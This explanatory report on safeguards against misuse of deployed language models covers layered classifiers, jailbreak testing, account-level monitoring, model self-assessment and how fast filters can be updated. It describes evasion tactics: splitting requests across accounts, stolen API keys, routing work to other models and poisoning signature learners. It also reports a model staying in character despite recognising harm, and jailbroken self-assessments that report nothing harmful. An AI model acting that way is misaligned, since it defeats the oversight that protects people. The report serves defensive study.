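SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks from AI, tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on. The model and its filters together refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought they should refuse, up from 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. They allowed 95.3% of harmless biology requests, down from 99%. The share of dangerous requests answered fell by about half, but refusals of harmless requests became nearly five times as common.

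The 17.1% of dangerous requests that got through were not all serious failures. SecureBio and OpenAI may have different thresholds for what counts as dangerous, and SecureBio had noted that the answers GPT-5.6 Sol did give varied greatly in risk.

Four private companies also attacked GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI told them which layer had blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches, which also had access to the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' policies, found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploiting software flaws. OpenAI says it has added protections against these jailbreaks, and it considers some universal jailbreaks likely to exist for any model of this kind.

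One layer can hide the failure of another. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a benchmark in which an AI agent is asked to get around the checks that companies make before manufacturing DNA. With the biology classifiers switched off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of these requests, although earlier models had refused all of them. With the production safeguards on, the classifiers blocked every request.

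The complete system would have scored 100% in testing, which would have hidden the problem. SecureBio found it because OpenAI had supplied versions with different layers switched off. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on 30 October, and OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers. The public release followed on 17 November.

This is also the clearest example of a second layer working, because the classifiers caught requests that the model itself would have helped with. But as SecureBio points out, an attacker may get past the classifiers with a jailbreak, and an operator may switch them off for trusted customers. Either would leave only the model's own refusals as protection.

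The strength of that layer can change greatly from one release to the next. On a fixed set of jailbreaks about severe biological harm, without other safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.3% and GPT-6 Astra refused 98.2%. OpenAI had designed the attacks to beat earlier models, which exaggerates the improvement, but half of them came from an attacking program that was not used in GPT-6 Astra's training. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI then saw resistance to jailbreaks fall in both GPT-6.2 models and adjusted what they refuse, which only partly offset the decline.

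### Narrow subjects and unmeasured misses

The strongest results for layered classifiers concern mass-casualty weapons, where false positives do relatively little harm. Filtering fraud would require distinguishing deceptive sales letters from ordinary ones, and the difference often depends on facts that aren't in the conversation.

A strict boundary can exclude a lot of useful cybersecurity work. OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra would write proof-of-concept exploits, programs that defenders use to confirm that a software flaw is real. The model completed 2.4% of these tasks under the standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a configuration for approved security teams. The requests were the same in both cases, so whether a task was permitted depended only on what OpenAI knew about who was asking.

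Building such a system also takes resources that most operators lack. Anthropic needed language models to write the training data, a specially trained classifier, access to the protected model's internal states and thousands of hours of paid red-teaming. An operator that uses a model through someone else's API usually can't read its internal states, and has to rely on the provider's filters or run a separate classifier. Running costs have fallen sharply, but every new model needs its own probe and a new round of tests. The tests also have to cover the surrounding software, because errors there can let attacks through.

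The greatest uncertainty is how much real misuse these systems catch. In the shadow deployment, Anthropic's final system would have refused 500 exchanges per million, but the researchers do not report how many of those were misuse. If misuse is very rare, most were probably false alarms. Any misuse among the other 999,500 is even harder to count, because the probe, the classifier or the two combined scored it as harmless. Paid attackers work on questions that the researchers chose and report their successes to collect a reward, whereas a real attacker who succeeded would have good reason to keep quiet and might never ask anything alarming in a single exchange.

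## Monitoring conversations and accounts over time

A filter that checks each exchange separately ignores the user's earlier requests. An operator that keeps records can look for misuse across a whole conversation, an account's history, or the traffic of many accounts.

### What a single exchange leaves out

A user can split a harmful project into requests that each look harmless. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, an Iranian spyware developer broke the work into ordinary web-development requests. Claude refused nine out of ten of the developer's openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the developer spread the work over later, smaller sessions.

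Those refusals were strong evidence about the person asking, but a filter that keeps no record of them cannot use that evidence. Even a record for each account might have held only some of the refusals, because the developer used free accounts in 16 organisations with one user each.

Sometimes the harm depends on facts outside the conversation. A studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps and told customers that the service was fully human, although Claude played many of the matches. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 invented characters, who talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-playing app, and nothing in the conversations revealed that the studio had told customers the matches were human.

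Repeated probing is much easier to see in a log than in any one request. Several Chinese AI companies have secretly trained their own models on Claude's answers, a practice that Anthropic calls illicit distillation. One of them sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for extracting its private reasoning, and then used the few techniques that worked in a larger campaign. Any one of the failed requests could pass for an odd question, but together they were plainly a search for a technique that worked. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (February 2026) found in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that automated attacks that were hard to catch individually raised many flags during development, which favours monitoring traffic in batches.

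Attackers can spread requests across many accounts so that each account's log looks ordinary. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of about six requests per account per day, too few for a per-account volume limit to catch.

### How flags add up

A flag from a check that catches 90% of misuse and wrongly flags 1% of harmless exchanges multiplies the odds of misuse by 90 (90% ÷ 1%). If *k* exchanges all raise independent flags, the odds become:

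odds after *k* flags = starting odds × 90^*k*

If one account in 100,000 belongs to someone misusing the service, one flag raises the probability of misuse to only 0.09%. A second raises it to about 7.5%, and a third to about 88%. Three flags from a mediocre check can therefore justify an investigation that one flag could not.

This calculation assumes that false alarms fall on innocent people at random, but in practice the same people trigger them repeatedly. A biologist may ask about pathogens every working day, and a penetration tester, whom companies pay to break into their systems, may ask for attack code just as often.

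Suppose one innocent account in 1,000 belongs to such a specialist, and the check flags 90% of the exchanges specialists send. Its overall false-positive rate can still be 1% if it flags about 0.9% of exchanges from other innocent accounts. The table compares the probability of misuse under the two assumptions.

| Flags in a row | False alarms strike at random | Specialists get most repeat alarms |
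|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 88% | 1.0% |

After three flags, nearly all the innocent accounts still under suspicion belong to specialists. Specialists outnumber misusers a hundred to one, and the check flags both groups equally often, so even forty more flags would leave the probability that a flagged account belongs to a misuser at 1%.

The operator needs evidence that separates the specialists from the misusers. If half of the misusers but only 1% of the specialists hide where they connect from, finding a hidden connection raises the probability of misuse from 1% to about a third. Verifying people's professions in advance also helps. If the operator had verified nine in ten specialists and set their accounts aside, three flags on one of the remaining accounts would mean a 9% chance of misuse.

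The number of flags also means little without the number of checks. Even if false flags occur at random, someone who sends 300 harmless requests a month can expect three from this check, and has a 58% chance of getting at least three. A monitor therefore has to count unflagged exchanges in the user's favour, as the cumulative-sum rule does when harmless-looking turns lower its total.

Weak evidence also adds up if it all comes from one account. For example, a project might involve 30 requests, each 1.5 times as likely to come from a misuser as from an innocent user. If the evidence is independent, together they raise the odds of misuse from one in 100,000 to nearly two to one, a probability of about 66%. If the requests are split equally among three accounts, the probability for each account is only about 0.06%. The evidence is then of little use until the operator recognises that the accounts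 belong together.

An operator can also use an account's history to decide how strictly to filter its next request. Anthropic's *Our approach to user safety* describes filters that the company may temporarily make more sensitive for users who repeatedly break its rules, and relax after a period of few or no violations. This follows from Bayes' rule, because the same suspicious score is more likely to indicate misuse on an account with past misuse. But if the operator counted unreviewed flags as violations, a specialist whose legitimate requests triggered false alarms would face a stricter filter and then more false alarms.

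### Asking the model to assess the conversation

Counting flags over time requires a check that takes little enough compute to run on all traffic. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) described one that Anthropic had been using since June. After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves, how high a priority it should have for human review, and whether Claude refused, then gives a one-sentence explanation.

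A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), adds that users do not see this extra exchange and that it does not become part of the later conversation. The report puts the additional computing at less than 2%. The added computing is small because the model has just processed the conversation and its calculations are still in memory, whereas a separate classifier would have to read everything again.

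Claude learned the task from a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which read the full safety rules and wrote example assessments. Reinforcement learning then rewarded Claude for several things, including correct verdicts, correct categories, and priority scores close to the stronger model's.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that Zhang and colleagues counted as potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Another classifier, a stronger model with written instructions, supplied the labels, so these figures measure how often the two agree. The share of all real misuse that self-assessment catches is unknown.

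Suppose the stronger classifier finds 80% of misuse and has no false positives. Self-assessment would then catch 78% of that 80%, or about 62% of all misuse, plus whatever it finds among the conversations the stronger classifier missed. Its total could be anywhere from 62% to 82%. The lower end is more likely if the two models tend to miss the same misuse, which is plausible when one of them learned the task from a model much like the other.

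More capable models did far better. In a test of four sizes of model reported by 凤凰网, the smallest caught about 16% of violations at a 1% false-positive rate and the largest caught 96%. Removing all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data hardly reduced detection of either. The model evidently relies on a general ability to recognize what people are trying to do, which signature-based filters lack.

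On a busy service, even a 1% false-positive rate produces far more false flags than reviewers could read. The system therefore groups flags by organisation each night and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in one day to the safety team. If false positives were random, someone with 20 conversations a day would have only about a one in 1,000 chance of getting three or more that day. An infectious-disease laboratory would get them much more often, so the accuracy of this method depends heavily on how well the priority score separates the laboratory's questions from a misuser's.

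Self-assessment worked poorly as a way to block requests immediately. According to 凤凰网, it reduced attackers' success only from 79% to 54%, because attackers can see which message was blocked and keep trying variations. Attackers who get a normal answer don't learn that they were flagged, but they also get the answer. That may be acceptable for a fraud that needs weeks of help, since a ban the next morning prevents most of the harm, but a single answer about a weapon could cause harm the same evening.

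Monitoring over time has uncovered large-scale misuse. One customer's traffic contained more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to NCMEC. In September, monitoring also uncovered a group using Claude Code to automate scams in which the fraudster first wins the victim's trust.

### Can a deceived model review itself?

Andrew O'Shei, a software developer and teacher, objects in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* (2026) that self-assessment relies on the model that has just given the answer. O'Shei calls this a "circular dependency" because it assumes that asking the model to reflect will free it from the attacker's framing. A small separate classifier is worse at interpreting content, but the jailbreak that worked on the main model has not affected it.

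The dating apps offer some evidence that a model can recognise harm and continue anyway. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, including some where a user disclosed serious illness or acute distress, Claude's private reasoning identified the harm, but its reply stayed in character. If asked directly afterwards about the harm, Claude might have flagged it. Because self-assessment comes after the answer, the model can also see where a series of innocent questions was leading.

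However, more than half of the attacks still succeeded when attackers could adapt to the assessment, so a persistent attacker can evidently get the same model to give a harmful answer and report nothing harmful. The objection is therefore a good reason to keep independent checks, as O'Shei expects companies to do, but not to drop self-assessment. Zhang and colleagues use self-assessment as an additional layer and report that it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed, so its errors do not completely overlap with those of the other methods.

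### How Anthropic found some of the operations

In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would take place at a military research institute and could make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more dangerous. The combination of subject and institution worried Anthropic enough to investigate further.

The request led to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform disguised where its traffic came from and used a service with zero data retention, which hid the content. But its developers did their own programming through accounts outside that service, where they discussed their customers' annoyance at the safety filters. It is unclear how long the platform had been running by then. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm, and the same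 research could help develop vaccines.

In this case, investigators found dozens of users from one correct flag because they looked beyond the blocked request. Without that investigation, the flag would have counted as one success for the filter, and the platform would have continued as before.

Attackers can also hide an operation by using stolen credentials. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, news organisations and think tanks, and gained access to at least 14 of 42 targets. The campaign ran for a month entirely on API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. The attacker rotated among the keys to mix the traffic with that of the legitimate owners, so each account had a good history and showed only part of the attack. In another case, a member of a criminal group used one stolen key for roughly three weeks.

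Account history can still help against stolen keys if the monitor compares new requests with the owner's usual ones. If a shop's customer-service account starts probing political parties' websites, its use has changed abruptly, even if each request on its own could come from a security tester. The comparison is harder when the owner is a software or security company.

Two influence operations were discovered only because outsiders reported them. One was an account in the Central African Republic that produced daily pro-Russian material for a radio station. Most of the material looked like the work of an ordinary local journalist. Anthropic began its review after a tip from INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner, which investigates Russian influence. The other operation, in Kenya, wrote political posts in batches of exactly 50 and made them look like spontaneous public opinion. OpenAI warned Anthropic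 after seeing related activity on its own service.

A filter would have had little chance of catching either operation, because campaign staff and journalists write partisan text every day. The operations were deceptive because of who had commissioned the text and how it would appear. Anthropic's logs did not contain this information, though outsiders could see it.

These cases do not show how much misuse the monitoring catches, because Anthropic chose them as its most notable and novel discoveries and they exclude undiscovered operations. A separate Anthropic analysis covers 832 accounts it banned for cyber-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and attributes their discovery to both automated safeguards and human investigations. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has also drawn attention to illicit distillation since early 2025, and that Google published a tracker of it in 2026.

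### Searching old conversations

An operator that keeps its transcripts can search them later for something it failed to check for at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message people had sent during the affected period and flag harmful biological content.

The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to find weaknesses. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have had both harmful and harmless uses.

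The search of 133 million chats was manageable because it left only 92 transcripts for people to read. The result depends on how much Claude Sonnet 5 missed. Red-teaming would also have been a good cover for misuse, and Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its contractors. If ten of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have had a 43% chance of including none of them.

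Searches can also start from a type of user. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for harm as well as benefit. Such a search raises the base rate of misuse in the activity reviewed, but it also means examining many scientists' work because of who employs them.

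### Customers whose data the operator does not keep

None of these searches is possible under a zero-retention contract, because the evidence that builds up over weeks is lost. An operator could delete the text but keep the flags and count them for each account. A reviewer would then have nothing to read and could not tell a biologist from someone misusing the model.

Customers who want zero retention often have good reasons, such as protecting patients' records or clients' secrets. They also have reason to want monitoring, because Anthropic warns that theft of a customer's credentials is difficult to detect without watching traffic for abnormal behaviour. Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers in fields such as finance and healthcare to develop Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the stored data in the customer's own cloud. Until the system was ready, the company allowed eligible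 customers to use Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 without data retention.

The system entered public beta in November 2026. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that it helps zero-retention customers spot misuse spread across many requests, which checks on single exchanges miss.

Having customers review the flags on their own accounts should work best when the customer is honest but someone has stolen its key or an employee is misusing its access. A bank's security staff know which of their colleagues write attack code as part of their job, so they can probably judge a flag better than Anthropic could. This review offers much less protection when the customer itself is misusing the model. If the flags had gone only to the developers of the covert biology platform, the developers would have learned which requests to send elsewhere.

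Keeping conversation data reduces the privacy of users who are not attackers. A system that assesses every conversation examines millions of innocent ones, and each false alarm that reaches a reviewer lets a stranger read someone's private questions. Requiring several flags before anyone reads an account's conversations makes this less common, but the innocent users still affected are mostly people whose work or troubles lead them to ask questions that resemble misuse.

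### New accounts and models that nobody monitors

A banned user who opens a new account starts again with a clean record. In the earlier calculation, three flags raised the odds to seven to one, but a new account returns them to one in 100,000 unless the operator can link it to the old one. The people behind the biology platform regained access within days of the ban, and within weeks they were working on the platform again from consumer subscriptions under new identities. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that the Chinese company Alibaba was using for distillation, the traffic quickly moved to a second group.

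Returning users can be recognized by their habits. A fake-news business run by one person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts, but its software always requested 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image descriptions at a time. Anthropic built detections around such habits in several cases. These are also signatures, but they describe how an operator works rather than how an attack is worded. Much like the fixed file names in Hortea and colleagues' study of rewritten malware, the request format is a useful signature because other parts of the operator's software depend on it. An operator who suspects that the format led to detection can still change it quickly.

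Anthropic can also demand proof of identity when it sees signs that someone is reselling access or connecting from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. This makes new accounts harder to get, but it doesn't stop people from using stolen keys, whose owners may have passed every check. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) also allows the company to respond more mildly, by warning users or limiting their access, when it only suspects a violation. This suits the many cases where several flags make misuse plausible but far from certain.

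Some users move the suspicious part of their work to other models. After the ban, the biology platform's developers changed it to send sensitive requests to more permissive models, and tested that those requests never reached Claude. In Anthropic's logs, this would look like a fall in misuse. The dating studio also used several companies' models, one for the conversations and others for suggested replies and pictures, so no company could see the whole operation in its own records. Warnings between companies, like OpenAI's about Kenya, are one of the few ways to fill such gaps.

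No company can monitor conversations or accounts when the model runs on the user's own computers. A consultant, probably based in Mali's capital, used Claude to design a surveillance platform for the country's intelligence service that covers about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, which ended Claude's help with the software. The finished platform runs on local models at the customer's premises, where Anthropic has no logs to read and no account to suspend.

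## How quickly filters can be updated

When a monitor or an outside tip reveals an attack that the filters missed, the operator can update the filters to block it. The attacker can then change the attack, so how much the update helps depends on how long each side takes to respond.

### The update cycle

Before a filter can block a new attack, someone has to notice the attack, turn it into a rule or training examples, test the changed filter for false alarms and deploy it. Suppose an operator takes this long:

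| Step | Hours |
|---|---|
| Noticing the attack | 72 |
| Writing a rule | 4 |
| Testing it for false alarms | 8 |
| Deploying it | 12 |
| Total | 96 |

Suppose also that the attacker needs 24 hours to get past each new rule. The attacker then has a working jailbreak for 96 hours, none for 24, and so on. If *D* is the operator's total time and *V* is the attacker's, then:

share of time with a working attack = *D* ÷ (*D* + *V*)

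Here that is 96 ÷ 120, or 80%. Writing the rule instantly would lower it only to 79%, but noticing the attack in three hours would lower it to 53%. A broader rule that took attackers ten days to get around would lower it to 29%, and combining that rule with the faster detection would lower it to 10%. This operator should therefore work on noticing attacks sooner and writing broader rules before trying to write rules faster.

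An attacker who prepares several variants in advance can switch to another as soon as one stops working. *V* is then zero, and the attacker always has a working jailbreak unless a rule also catches the spare variants.

### Delays in antivirus coverage

An antivirus company has to find new malware and then get an update onto every customer's computer. During outbreaks such as Mydoom, the testing organisation AV-Test checked 24 companies for updates every five minutes. Even a fast update might not be enough, because detection can be incomplete at first, as Marx notes in *Antivirus outbreak response testing and impact*.

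Most malware gets less attention than Mydoom did. In *CloudAV*, Oberheide, Cooke and Jahanian (2008) checked when McAfee's weekly signature files first detected each of 7,220 samples collected over a year. The average delay was 48 days and the median was 40. These figures leave out the 29% of samples that McAfee had not detected by the end, so the full average must be longer. But using weekly files can overstate a delay by up to a week, and the test covered only one company's product.

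Other products also did worse on recent malware. With up-to-date signatures, the average product detected 82% of the whole year's samples but only 52% of those from the last day. Few samples arrived on any one day, but the average for the last week was also low, at 60%. Ten products run together detected 98% of the year's samples and 88% of the last day's, so the products evidently missed different samples.

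Oberheide and colleagues also designed their system to keep copies of files and rescan them whenever an antivirus company updated its signatures. Rescanning lets administrators find which computers opened a malicious file, though it can't prevent the original infection. An operator that stores conversations can likewise rescan them after each new rule.

### How trained malware detectors age

Learned detectors also become outdated as attacks change. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) tested this on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. Two published detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid, had F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.83 when the years were mixed at random. When they were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on later ones, their scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32.

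Random mixing inflates the scores because malware comes in families of similar programs. A detector trained on a program released in 2016 can then recognise others from the same family in the test, but a detector deployed at the end of 2014 could not have been trained on that program.

The researchers then tried retraining the detectors every month. Labelling apps takes work, so in some tests they labelled only the apps that the detector was least sure about. The table gives the average F1 score over the two test years.

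| Apps labelled | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 709 (1%) | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 7,189 (10%) | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 71,988 (all) | 0.82 | 0.68 |

For Drebin, labelling 1% of the apps gave more than half the benefit of labelling them all. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company could label 80 apps a day by hand. At that rate, labelling 1% would take about nine days of work spread over two years, while labelling all of them would take 900 days, which is longer than the two years.

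Even complete retraining did not restore either detector's score from the random test. The detector is always trained on last month's apps and has to classify this month's. An extended version of the study, *TESSERACT* (2024), also warns that retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

### Automatic signatures and poisoned samples

In the early 2000s, experts usually wrote a worm's signature by hand, hours or days after the worm appeared. Newsome, Karp and Song automated this work in *Polygraph* (2005), even for worms that change form with every infection.

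A worm exploits a particular flaw in a program, and some of its bytes usually have to stay the same for the exploit to work. The Polygraph paper examined more than fifteen flaws and found that nearly all required such bytes. Each fixed piece may be too short or too common to identify the worm alone, so Polygraph combines several. For one worm that attacked web servers, the best single piece also matched 0.008% of harmless connections. Requiring all the pieces in the right order reduced this to 0.0008% and still caught every variant in the test.

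Polygraph needed at least three samples of a worm because any two share some bytes by chance, and a signature that includes those bytes misses other variants. With 100 samples of a single worm, it produced a signature in under ten seconds.

In practice, the samples would come from an automatic detector that sometimes picks up harmless traffic by mistake. Polygraph still produced good signatures when 80% of its samples were harmless. But in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006) showed that a worm could stop Polygraph from reliably producing useful signatures by sending misleading traffic along with its real attacks. About 50% deliberate noise was enough. Deliberate noise does more damage than accidental noise because the attacker can design it to lead the program towards the wrong pattern.

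Attackers could also plant harmless traffic that matches a future signature, so that the signature appears to cause false alarms and the defender discards it. Newsome and colleagues suggest testing signatures on traffic about a month old, which would force attackers to prepare that far ahead. *Paragraph*, a later paper by the same group, discusses malicious training data again and compares worm detection with spam filtering.

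In *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries*, Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008) proved that, under common assumptions, an attacker can force any algorithm that learns signatures to make a minimum number of mistakes. They also identified conditions that weaken this limit.

If an operator automatically turns suspicious prompts into filter rules, attackers can poison those rules, because they write many of the prompts. Having a person check the prompts first makes poisoning harder but slows each update.

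### Blocking a class of jailbreaks after one example

Prompts lack the fixed bytes that Polygraph relied on, but a language model can generate many variants of a jailbreak, and a classifier can learn what they have in common. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael et al., 2024) tested this idea on six published jailbreak strategies and three models, including GPT-4o.

The researchers gave the defence one successful example of each strategy. A language model then wrote about 1,000 similar prompts per strategy, each asking for something different, and the researchers used them to update the filter in five ways. The best method was to fine-tune (further train) an existing classifier. This reduced the success of new attacks by a factor of more than 240 when they used the same strategies, and by a factor of more than 15 when they used altered versions. The researchers adjusted the threshold to avoid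 refusing more harmless prompts than before.

Fine-tuning on the observed examples alone left an average success rate of about 12% across both sets of attacks, while adding the generated prompts reduced it to about 1.3%.

Regular expressions written by a language model also reduced attackers' success more than 15-fold when they reused the same strategy, but did much worse than the fine-tuned classifier on altered versions. An operator might therefore use a regular expression to block copies quickly, then replace it with a retrained classifier.

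These results suggest, encouragingly, that a filter can learn a lot from one example, but the models tested are now old. The test also left out the time an operator needs to notice a successful attack, which was three-quarters of the invented cycle above. The altered versions were fixed in advance, so nobody was trying to beat the updated filter. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how an operator updates its filter may be able to design attacks that get around the method.

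### Retraining as jailbreaks change

*JailbreaksOverTime* tested how quickly a jailbreak detector becomes outdated, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's prompts missed 0.2% of jailbreaks initially and 5.5% nine months later.

The researchers then retrained the detector every week without any new human labels. The current version labelled that week's prompts, and the researchers trained the next version on those labels as if they were correct. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, weekly retraining reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3% over the whole period. Retraining with human labels did no better.

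This works only if new jailbreaks resemble old ones closely enough for the current version to recognise them. If that version labels a new kind of attack harmless, the next version learns the same mistake. The method also needs enough human labels at the start. When the researchers began with one week of human labels instead of a month and retrained every two months, the detector did no better than one they never retrained.

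The test probably makes the method look more reliable than it would be in practice. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from 76 templates, which the researchers combined with different harmful requests and sampled according to the templates' popularity on a website. Many weeks therefore contained more copies of familiar attacks. The researchers also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or did not try to evade it. If a detector learns from its own verdicts, a patient attacker may be able to influence them, much as a worm could mislead Polygraph.

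The researchers built a second tool to find unfamiliar jailbreaks by testing a prompt's effect rather than its wording. When a model gives a harmful answer, the tool separates the harmful request from the rest of the prompt. It then tries the rest with ten other harmful requests on a small model. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the tool flags the prompt as a jailbreak.

On two types of machine-generated attack that were not in the training data, this tool caught 51% and 79% of the prompts that had produced harmful answers, while the weekly retrained detector caught 10% and 14%. The tool cannot prevent the first harmful answer, because it needs one to begin its test, and its false-positive rate is about 1%. It is better suited to alerting analysts to new attacks, which could shorten the slowest step of the cycle.

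### From a threat report to a new filter

Operators can also learn about attacks from published research. Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks*, describe how Cisco does this. Every night, software collects new papers and security reports and gives each a priority score from 0 to 5:

priority = (*T* + 0.5*M* + *S* + 0.5*E*) ÷ 3

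*T* is the priority of the attack technique, *M* is the priority of the affected models, *S* is the credibility of the source and *E* is how easy the attack is to carry out. If *T*, *M* and *E* are all 4 and *S* is 2, the priority is 3.3. With a fully credible source, it would be 4.3. Papers posted before peer review get a lower credibility score, partly because some of their attacks are only theoretical. Analysts may therefore take longer to get to a practical attack that first appears in such a paper.

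A language model drafts a report on each high-priority attack, and an analyst corrects it. If the attack has a recognisable pattern, a person writes a YARA rule for it. The company runs this rule on its stored prompts, compares the results with those of the old rules, and gradually releases the new rule to customers. Meanwhile, other software uses the attack technique to generate training data for the learned detectors.

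Updating a learned detector takes "several days to weeks". A rule affects only prompts that match it, but retraining can change a detector's verdicts on prompts unrelated to the new attack. Cisco therefore runs the new version in shadow mode beside the live one and compares their behaviour. It then moves customers over gradually and keeps the old version available in case something goes wrong. Swanda and colleagues justify this caution by citing security companies whose faulty updates caused enough false alarms to break customers' systems.

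All the authors work for Cisco, which sells the filters. They say customer use has validated the system, but they give no detection rates and do not report how long a typical rule takes from first report to release. The design sensibly combines quick rules with slower retraining, but they give no evidence that it is faster than the attackers.

### When a fast update is enough

A fast update is most useful against a jailbreak that many people copy. Suppose 1,000 people would use a published jailbreak, spread evenly over 100 days. If the operator blocks it after four days, about 40 people will have used it, and it will fail for the other 960. For spam or ordinary fraud, that would be a good result, especially if the operator can find the first 40 in its logs.

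The same update could come far too late if one of those 40 people wanted a single answer that could cause serious harm. Peng and colleagues say that rapid response alone may be inadequate in such cases and works better when an attacker needs a long series of answers. For the most dangerous subjects, a filter has to stop new attacks the first time they are used.

Updating a filter also doesn't help against an attack that nobody notices. A group that keeps its jailbreak private and uses it sparingly may never trigger a monitor. Paying researchers to report jailbreaks can reveal some of these attacks, but only if the researchers discover the same methods themselves.
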